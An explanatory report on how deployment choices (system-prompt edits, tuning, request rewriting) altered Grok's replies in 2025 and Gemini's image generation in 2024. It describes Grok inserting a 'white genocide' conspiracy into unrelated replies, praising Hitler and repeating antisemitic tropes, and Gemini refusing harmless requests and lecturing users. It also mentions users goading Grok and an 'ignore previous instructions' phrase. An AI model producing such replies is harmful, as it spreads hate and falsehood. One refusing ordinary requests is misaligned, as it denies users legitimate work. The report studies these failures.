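# How changes to instructions and tuning altered the behaviour of Grok and Gemini

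## Capability, behaviour and the parts of a deployed chatbot

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social platform X, where users can tag it in a thread and get a public reply. Gemini is Google's chatbot, which also generates images. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory in replies to unrelated questions. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", as Goedecke recounts in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok*. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people because tuning meant to show a range of people had produced historically inaccurate images.

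People cite these episodes together because, as they usually tell them, none began with a more able model. A developer changed some instructions or some tuning, and the product's answers changed a great deal. Anyone who hopes to foresee how later AI systems will act by watching how able they become has to reckon with that. (xAI kept its name through 2024 and 2025, then merged with the rocket company SpaceX, became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), and is now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, the name that appears in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026).)

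### One message through the system

Suppose a post on X claims that a medieval castle was built in eight days. Someone tags the chatbot in a reply, asking whether the claim is true and requesting a drawing of the king who built the castle.

A neural network, a large web of connected nodes, produces the system's text. Its *weights* are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly one node affects another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that pre-training, the main training run, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, and a user's question does not change them. Two systems with the same weights run the same model.

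A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model is likely to follow with a similar question about Germany. *Fine-tuning* is training after pre-training that adjusts the model's weights to change how it responds. Developers first train the model on prompts paired with good answers. About 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, have been enough to get a model to follow instructions it was not trained on. People then rank several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they ranked highly. The fine-tuned model answers "Paris", a fact that was already in its weights before fine-tuning.

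A company can release new model weights and withdraw them within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly more eager to please. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

Before the castle question reaches the model, software places a *system prompt* ahead of it, containing the developer's standing instructions on identity, tone, tools and refusals. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) likens these instructions to a configuration file. The model reads them as text, and its weights don't change. Edits take effect immediately, as Neumann, Pi and Singh point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026). xAI revised Grok's instructions several times within one week of July 2025, and OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system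 prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. The company that built the model sets base instructions, and a business that builds a product on the model may add its own within the limits that company allows. Both sets take precedence over the user's instructions.

The model also reads the post about the castle, the rest of the thread and whatever a web search brings back. Everything it reads before it answers, including its instructions, is its *context*. The developer decides whether the model searches and how much of the thread it sees, but anybody can add to the context by posting in the thread or publishing a web page. Neumann and colleagues reproduce a ranking in which search results have the lowest authority, so the model should not obey the words "ignore previous instructions" on a web page. A system prompt can give the thread more influence. One of the lines that xAI blamed for the July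 replies, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), was an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering.

Chatbots often hand a picture request to an image generator, and software may rewrite the request on the way. "The king who built it" might become a longer description with a setting, a style and perhaps the looks of the person shown. The user may never see this longer version. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a chatbot, and the closest to this rewriting step is a filter that modifies an input before the model processes it. Output filters block or alter a finished answer. A filter can follow written rules, or it can be a small trained model with its own weights, which can be retrained without changing the main model.

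| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Do the main model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | The developer | Weeks or months | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public | Days, to release or withdraw an update | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer, or a business building on the model | At once | No |
| Thread and search results | The developer selects; users and web publishers supply | Minute by minute | No |
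| Rewriting of image requests | The developer | At once for written rules, longer for a trained rewriter | No |
| Output filters | The developer | At once for written rules, longer for a trained filter | No |

*Configuration* is everything a developer sets around fixed weights: system prompt, context, search tools, request rewriting and filters. Sun and colleagues make much the same distinction, defining an AI model as the trained numbers plus the architecture needed to run them, and an AI system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Some developers freeze a model's original weights and attach a small set of extra trained numbers, called an adapter. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, which seems right,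 since it works only by adjusting what the original weights do.

Companies use these terms more loosely. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, also covers safety filters that belong to the product. Courts have had to distinguish more strictly between a model and the parts around it. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, over obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

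In this report, a *deployment-level choice* is a developer's decision about configuration or late fine-tuning, as opposed to building a more capable model. The term deliberately includes some changes to the model's weights, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### Ability and its use

*Capability* is what a model can do when put to the task, such as solve a problem or tell a harmful request from a harmless one. *Behaviour* is what a system tends to do in use: which questions it answers, what it asserts, in what tone, and what it refuses. For example, a hotel receptionist who speaks French and English might greet guests in both languages at one hotel, then move to another where the manager wants English only. Her French is still as good as it was, but guests at the second hotel would have no reason to suspect she speaks it.

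In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users with randomly assigned political identities questioned six deployed chatbots and pressed for a direct answer. Every chatbot agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza. On abortion, some of them declined to take a side with most or all users, and Timoneda concludes that "political restraint is a policy, not a missing capacity". The pizza control shows that these systems can take a side and agree with a user. It is weaker evidence of how well a system that declines to take a side on abortion would argue for one.

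The words "when it is set to do it" are important to the definition because a model that refuses every chemistry question scores zero on a chemistry test but may still know plenty of chemistry. Reasoning ability can be hidden in a similar way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper attributes this to an ability already in the pre-trained weights, with the examples teaching the model to lay out its reasoning in explicit steps. It draws the strong conclusion that no later training can bring out a capability that pre-training never supplied.

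The claim that pre-training sets a ceiling on capability may be too strong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use. These gains are compatible with such a ceiling only if most of them drew out abilities the models already had, and it is hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching a new one. Anyone who says that Grok's or Gemini's capability held steady across a change therefore needs to have tried equally hard to bring it out before and after.

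### Same weights, same capability

A model's weights can change without changing its capability. Fine-tuning changes the weights by definition, but the model may still be able to do everything it could do before. If the weights stay the same, the model's abilities do too, although the product around it can still gain or lose abilities. The chatbot in the castle example, for instance, could not look anything up without its search tool.

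Whether tuning can change a model's behaviour while leaving its capabilities intact has to be measured, but there is some reason to expect this of safety fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports a 2024 argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses certain behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Developers have therefore tried to keep models from acquiring unwanted capabilities by filtering the training data. One team that did this with models of 6.9 billion weights found that they still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. Safety behaviour added by fine-tuning is easier to undo, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses an ability and filtering prevents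 the model from acquiring it.

The evidence that capability stayed the same is weaker for Gemini than for Grok. xAI blamed Grok's July replies on lines in its instructions. If that account is correct and complete, the model's weights did not change, and neither did its capability. Google referred to tuning, which can mean changing the weights or changing the system around them, so the claim that Gemini's capability stayed the same needs separate evidence. An unchanged product name is not evidence for either model, since GPT-4o kept its name when it was updated in April 2025.

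The depth of a change also does not determine how much it matters. Sun and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg for deciding when modifying a model should create new legal duties. The proposal classes a new system prompt as an insubstantial modification and training on human feedback as a substantial one. This ranking is a sensible guide to how much work the developer did, but Grok's July replies are strong evidence against using it to predict what users will read.

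### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument that people build on the episodes runs as follows.

1. The outputs departed greatly from what came before, or from what the developer intended.
2. Capability stayed the same.
3. Deployment-level choices caused the departure.
4. So large changes in behaviour need no change in capability.
5. So the behaviour of later models cannot be read off a capability trend.

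Step 1 includes an alternative because the cases differ. Grok had been giving ordinary replies for months, so its changed behaviour can be compared with those. Gemini's pictures of people were a new feature, and the natural comparison is with what Google intended.

Step 3 is a causal claim, and other causes are possible: users may have baited the chatbot, a search may have returned poisonous material, or the company may have changed the model on the same day without announcing it. Developers can test these possibilities internally. Timoneda warns that an outside observer usually cannot tell which of the many steps in building an assistant produced a given behaviour, and so depends heavily on the company's account.

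Step 4 is only the claim that something can happen, so one clear case is enough to prove it. Even if the Gemini case failed at step 2, either Grok episode alone could support the conclusion.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 4 to step 5. Developers might be free to give a model of any ability almost any manner, yet make similar choices as their models improve because they face similar customers, laws and risks of embarrassment. Capability would then be a fair guide to behaviour in most years, with occasional exceptions such as Grok's behaviour in July 2025. Greater capability could also change behaviour directly, since a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse fewer harmless ones. Step 5 therefore needs a further premise, that developers' choices vary widely and independently of capability, and three episodes at two companies are weak evidence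 for that.

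## Grok's unrequested political claims and antisemitic replies in 2025

Changes to Grok's instructions embarrassed xAI in February, May and July 2025. The February change was the smallest, and it is the easiest to follow because the instruction and the answers it altered were about the same subject.

### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in the third week of February. Users soon found replies that the company did not like. Asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok named Donald Trump and, in some conversations, Musk. xAI's quick fix was an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, as The Decoder reported in *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok also named Musk when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

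Around 23 February, users noticed a new line in Grok's search instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line applied to search results but didn't change what the model had learned about Musk in training, which may be why it only partly worked. Euronews (2025) described an archived conversation in which Grok replied that it lacked the data to name anyone for certain, then called Musk "a notable contender" and disclosed the instruction.

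Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its chief engineer, confirmed that the line was real. He wrote that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and that Musk had no part in the change (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, though it is unclear how long it had been there. By early March, Grok named Musk without hedging when Euronews asked the same question. The answer had weakened while the line was in place and recovered after it was removed, which is decent evidence that the line was responsible, though it comes from only a handful of conversations.

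The recovery did not last. In April The Decoder asked both Grok 2 and Grok 3 to name the largest source of misinformation, and each replied that it was hard to identify, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed, so The Decoder, in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), suspected another method, such as fine-tuning. The shift cannot have been complete, since AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) mentions a reply from around that spring that again pointed to Musk. If The Decoder is right, xAI can change the same answer in more than one way, so an unchanged prompt does not prove that the system is unchanged.

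### May: one subject under every post

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated topics. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, especially farmers, which a South African court had rejected. Police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft, as Nolan and Smith wrote in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (2025).

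When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the number, then added a paragraph on farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* reports that a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson of the Baltimore Orioles and got them with the same digression. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's reply opened with the claim of white genocide, according to MarketBeat's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025). Users who complained that a reply was off topic might get an apology, followed by more about South Africa.

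In these examples, Grok answered requests for information, such as HBO's count or Henderson's figures, before turning to South Africa, but when asked to confirm something, it tended to discuss only South Africa. It did this with Golbeck and with a user who asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, an exchange that Czopek quotes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). It did the same when someone asked whether Qatar had promised to invest in the United States, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025). A likely reason is that "is this true?" doesn't specify which claim to check. Golbeck's photo of a dog contained no claim, so if xAI's instructions contained one, Grok may have been giving a verdict on that. A few screenshots cannot confirm this explanation, but it fits the way the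 model receives its instructions.

The system prompt is part of the context for every reply, whatever the user has asked. This usually does no harm, because most instructions have a stated or implied condition. The model can generally tell, for example, that an instruction about medical questions doesn't apply to a question about a baseball score. But an instruction with no condition, or with one that every message meets, applies to every reply. Suppose a hotel manager leaves a note at the front desk that says, "If guests ask about the strike, tell them it ends on Friday." Without the first clause, a conscientious receptionist would tell every guest about the strike, including those who had asked about something else. Objecting would not help a guest much, because the note would still be on the desk the next time he came.

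xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and had got round the company's review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement and notes that xAI gave neither a name nor the technical details of the change. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. (Its later record of publishing the prompts is patchy.)

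By then the replies had stopped. The worst of them came over a few hours on Wednesday, and many of the posts were deleted. That day, Grok mostly described the claim of white genocide as debated or controversial, though it often mentioned that courts had rejected it. In the reply about HBO, it said it was sceptical of "both narratives". When Nolan and Smith asked about white genocide directly on Thursday, Grok called it a "widely debunked claim" with no credible evidence behind it. So the edit almost completely controlled the subject of the replies but had much less control over Grok's verdict, although calling the claim "debated" was more lenient than dismissing it outright, as Grok did the next day.

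Before xAI's statement, outside experts had already guessed that the system prompt was the cause. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a more careful change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken far longer to make. The argument about time is stronger, because an altered model can also give irrelevant replies. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out that botched fine-tuning can make a model apply a new pattern far too widely. In 2024, Anthropic amplified the parts of its model Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into answers about almost anything. Replies that start and stop within a day are therefore better evidence of an edited prompt than irrelevant replies alone.

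Grok was writing each reply afresh from the same material, as one would expect if the material was in its instructions. It explained the subject to one user in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character, and for another added it to a papal message retold in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. Golbeck thought that someone had "hard-coded" the answer, because the replies made nearly identical points when a chatbot's output normally varies. That can't be literally right if "hard-coded" means that software pasted in a fixed text.

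The exact wording of the edit is uncertain. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the original text, which told Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real and to reflect this in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci thought that an employee had meant to prescribe an answer to questions about racial violence but had botched the opening words, "When responding to queries", so that the instruction covered all queries. The phrase about unrelated queries is hard to reconcile with that theory, because it would make the breadth deliberate. The phrase may also be made up, since a model can copy text from its context but can also generate a plausible instruction to account for behaviour that users keep complaining about. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting chatbots, and Grok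 in particular, on this point.

News reports often called the replies "unprompted", which is accurate in the sense that the user's message had not raised the subject. Grok was probably responding both to the podcast's request and to an instruction that someone had written into its prompt a few hours before. Only the podcast's request was visible on X, so a reader of the thread could easily have concluded that Grok had developed an obsession with the subject.

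### The Holocaust death toll

Grok gave another strange answer that week, and its cause is much less clear. When asked on Thursday 15 May how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, it cited the historical figure of about six million, then expressed scepticism about it because people can manipulate numbers for political purposes. It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The Independent noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

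Grok later attributed its Holocaust answer to a "programming error" of 14 May and a rogue employee. xAI had given the same explanation for the South African replies, and Grok could have repeated it from the news. According to The Decoder, xAI did not clarify whether the edit behind those replies also caused the Holocaust answer. The edit is a plausible cause if Tufekci's text is genuine, since that text also included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. However, MarketBeat reported that the fixes were in place on Wednesday, a day before the Holocaust answer, which makes the edit a less likely cause.

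A standing instruction may also have contributed to the Holocaust answer. The prompt that xAI put on GitHub on Thursday described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and not blindly deferential to "mainstream authority or media", and nobody had called that line unauthorised. But it cannot fully explain the answer either. By Sunday, Grok was answering the same question with the six million figure and citing extensive evidence, although it still mentioned academic debate over exact numbers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the warning against deferring to the mainstream as part of Grok's instructions up to July, so the line was apparently still in place when the answer changed. The May edit may have lingered somewhere in the system after Wednesday, or the standing line may produce such an answer only occasionally, depending on the thread. Nobody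 outside xAI can tell without repeatedly testing the same question under each prompt, so the Holocaust answer should not count as a known effect of the May edit.

### July: a published line and a set of old ones

In July 2025, Grok was running under two sets of instructions whose periods overlapped. xAI had added one set to Grok's published prompt, and it said a code update had restored the other, made up of old lines, by mistake. The order of events matters for deciding which set led to the antisemitic replies.

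| Date (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Saturday 5 July | Grok repeats an antisemitic trope about Hollywood |
| About Sunday 6 July | xAI adds a line on "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update appends the old instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok praises Hitler; xAI removes the published line |
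| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok's replies on X |
| Night of 11 to 12 July | xAI explains the episode and turns the account back on |

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it described right-wing political violence in the United States as more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for its training. His announcement on 4 July therefore led people to expect a change in Grok's politics.

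The reply about Hollywood came the next day, according to Axios's *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). One user had written that films become hard to enjoy "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok mentioned anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. When a user asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios, as The Algemeiner reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic.

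Over the weekend xAI revised the published prompt. It added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and another telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* are consistent with a change on Sunday 6 July, while Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it on Monday. xAI may have edited the prompt more than once, since eWeek counts several edits between Sunday and Tuesday. xAI removed the line on politically incorrect claims on Tuesday.

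Outsiders learned about the old instructions only from xAI's explanation. In the list that xAI published, the code update had given the bot these directions, among others:

- mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post;
- be "maximally based" and truth-seeking, with jokes where appropriate ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to offend, especially liberals);
- tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
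- be extremely sceptical, and do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media;
- work out the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them in the reply;
- reply like a human, keep it engaging, and do not repeat what the post already contains;
- give no links or citations.

On 8 July an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. The account turned out to be a fake meant to provoke people. Grok linked it to a woman in a screenshot who appears to have had nothing to do with it, then commented on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a series of stereotypes. In another thread, someone asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok named Hitler, and when a user asked why he would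 be effective, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval.

Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Some users tried hard to provoke such replies. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other people got it to write violent rape narratives. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

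xAI stopped the replies on X that afternoon, a little over 16 hours after the code update. For a while Grok still answered with images. People could also go on using the chatbot in its private tab, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. A post on the Grok account that evening announced that xAI had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it, which sounds like an output filter. Musk's diagnosis on 9 July was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

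### What xAI blamed, and how mirroring works

At the end of the week, xAI apologized and gave a fuller explanation. Its staff had run ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the effect. They blamed the lines about offending people who are politically correct, reflecting a post's tone, and replying like a human while keeping it engaging. Together these lines had led Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances" for the sake of an engaging reply, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

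None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a person might follow them all without giving offence. The instruction about tone is the easiest to underestimate. Posts in a thread normally rank below the developer's instructions, but an instruction to reflect a post's tone gives the developer's authority to whatever tone strangers have chosen. A model following it would reply in a friendly way to a friendly question about gardening, and hatefully to a hateful post.

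The effect can also build up, because Grok's replies become part of the thread it reads before answering again. If Grok has made a sly hint about a surname, the tone it now has to match is already worse than in the original post. When the next user asks what the hint meant, Grok has to go further, because it is instructed to be engaging and not to repeat itself. xAI wrote that the instructions caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". That Grok also reinforces its own remarks is an inference from how the model reads a thread, but the exchange about the surname went much like that.

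To fix Grok, xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the code, tested the system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and published a new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that the new prompt again allowed politically incorrect claims, but only if "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" supported them. Another new line let Grok disregard a user's demand for a particular format or a partisan answer to a political question.

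### How well the explanation holds up

xAI was claiming both that the old lines caused the replies and that they had got into Grok's instructions by accident. Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second.

The timing supports xAI's account of the cause. For about a day before the code update, the published line on politically incorrect claims was in force by itself. Around then, people complained about partisan answers, such as one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". The praise of Hitler came after the update added the old lines. NPR and Czopek both connected the episode with the published line, but they were writing before xAI disclosed the others. Tufekci (2025), in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, also blames the published line. xAI restored a version of it when Grok came back, which suggests that the company, at least, did not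 think it dangerous without the others.

The ablations are the most direct evidence, but xAI described them very briefly. A convincing test would replay the same threads many times under each set of instructions, because a model's replies vary between runs, and count the antisemitic replies. It would need four conditions: neither set of instructions, the published line alone, the old lines alone, and both together. The published line could easily have encouraged politically incorrect claims while the old lines led Grok to make them in a thread's hostile tone. xAI reported which of the old lines mattered, but it gave no counts, and its explanation did not mention the published line. The ablations are still useful evidence, since engineers trying to get a product back online have good reason to find the right cause, but they do not show that the old lines alone would have been enough to produce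 the antisemitic replies.

xAI also stated that no other service using its models was affected. This is important because a model that had become antisemitic through training should have behaved that way wherever people used it. If the private tab ran the same weights and stayed normal while the public account praised Hitler, the difference must lie in the configuration. That would be a same-model comparison that nobody had planned. But the evidence for it is xAI's word, and a bad reply in a private chat is less likely to become public than one on X. The private tab also lacked the long hostile threads, so an unpleasant tendency in the model itself might have had less occasion to show there.

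Critics object that Grok did not need users to prompt it. Engadget writes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The best example is the remark about the surname, because the fake account's post was vile but Grok's reply introduced the antisemitism. This seriously weakens Musk's claim that Grok was too compliant, which puts most of the blame on users. It weakens xAI's longer explanation less, because a bot instructed to be engaging and unafraid of offending people could produce such a remark with no bigot in the thread to imitate. Screenshots also tend to leave out the earlier part of a conversation, so some replies that look unprompted may not have been.

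The reply about Hollywood is harder for xAI to explain. It came two days before the code update and apparently a day before the published line, so neither set of instructions can have caused it. Grok had given a very different answer in June, but the comparison is rough because that question was different and this one was leading. Still, something may have changed with the improvement that Musk announced on 4 July. The Grok account's statement on Tuesday evening referred to updating the model "where training could be improved", but four days later xAI said the fault had been independent of the underlying model. xAI's explanation covers only 8 July, so even if it is entirely correct, it leaves the days before unexplained.

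The claim of an accident is weaker than the claim about the cause. The old lines closely resembled what xAI already wanted from Grok. The line about being extremely sceptical of the mainstream was in the published prompt in May, and the line about offending people who are politically correct resembles one that xAI added on purpose that weekend. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the "tell it like it is" wording and did not find it, so outsiders could not check when the company had used it or whether it had really been retired. An accident is still plausible, because old code is sometimes reactivated by mistake and it is hard to see what xAI stood to gain from a chatbot that praised Hitler. But the old lines' resemblance to xAI's other instructions suggests that the accident restored an exaggerated version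 of a policy the company already had.

The problems continued after the lines were deleted. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Tufekci reports that when users soon asked it to name, in one word, the group chiefly responsible for mass migration to the West, it replied "Jews". Because the model was new and the question was designed to force a bad answer, this reply is weak evidence about what caused the replies on 8 July. Willison quotes xAI on two other faults in Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it could search the web and answer "MechaHitler", and when asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's.

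This dispute matters little to the argument about capability and behaviour, because both accounts attribute the replies to deployment-level choices. If xAI is right, software restored lines that people at the company had once written, and the model itself was unchanged. If the critics are right, the cause was either a line that xAI added deliberately or late training connected with the 4 July announcement. Late training would make it harder to show that Grok's capability stayed the same. But Grok 4 did not replace Grok 3 until the day after the replies, so a new, more capable model was not the cause.

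## Gemini's images of people in 2024

The pictures that embarrassed Google in February 2024 came from an attempt to correct a fault in image generators. An image model learns from pictures and their captions, and a caption such as "a doctor" rarely mentions the doctor's race or sex. When a user asks for a doctor, the model has to draw a specific person, and it tends to draw the kind of person most common in the pictures with that caption. OpenAI explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that such models match the distribution of their training data, including its biases. It also found that its own filtering of the data could make these biases worse.

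The results can be very lopsided. For *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" twenty times. Every picture showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, though any large collection of photographs of successful people would almost certainly be more varied. The gender bias can also go the other way. In OpenAI's own early trial of DALL-E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female.

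### Adding words to the request

A developer can work on the training data, fine-tune the image model on more varied pictures or, quickest of all, rewrite the user's request.

OpenAI began rewriting prompts for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. With the technique, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found a way to expose it.

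Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", and it drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", as New Scientist reported in *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). Software had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, and DALL-E 2 used it as the text of the sign. A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE". OpenAI then told the magazine that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" requests, in proportions based on the world's population.

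OpenAI's rule applied only to a generic person whose race or gender was unstated. The phrase "a German soldier in 1943" could easily meet that condition, because it mentions neither.

By October 2023, ChatGPT was rewriting requests for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI described the method in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company scored several setups on how closely the rewritten requests matched the behaviour it wanted. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with its old instructions and 64.0 with revised ones. Passing the revised output through a second model, fine-tuned for the job, raised the score to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI released the version that used only the revised instructions, because the higher-scoring ones added delay and complexity.

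OpenAI also warned that rewriting a request could change its meaning. Early versions had sometimes added people to scenes or given human characteristics to things that weren't human. This warning was public four months before Google launched its own similar feature.

Rewriting can also miss cases it should catch. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", the longer request it generated began with "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of twenty pictures showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the longer request did not mention diversity.

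### Launch, pause and return

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini. The launch post, *Bard's latest updates*, identified Imagen 2 as the image model and listed safeguards against violent or sexual content and pictures of named people. It did not mention any tuning to vary the people shown.

On Wednesday 21 February, users of X began sharing Gemini's pictures of the US Founding Fathers as people of colour. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people the next day, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Other pictures showed a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. The Associated Press could not verify which requests had produced the viral images, according to a copy of its story published by Value the Markets, *Google says its AI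 image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. The screenshots are therefore poor evidence of how often the fault occurred, but Google did not dispute that the fault was real.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

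One fault gave users the wrong picture, such as a mixed group when they asked for a medieval king, and the other gave them a lecture instead of a picture, such as when they asked for a white family. Users reported both, and The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) lists several refusals. For instance, Gemini lectured people about harmful stereotypes when they asked for a Norman Rockwell image, and it offered pictures of Lenin but not of Hitler. A rule that adds words to requests would not by itself cause refusals, so at least one other part of the system was probably involved. Raghavan wrote that the caution developed "over time", which could mean during development or in the three weeks after launch.

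The repair took much longer than Google expected. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that the feature would return in the next few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The next day, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable", in a memo quoted in NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and "robust evals and red-teaming" (systematic tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures).

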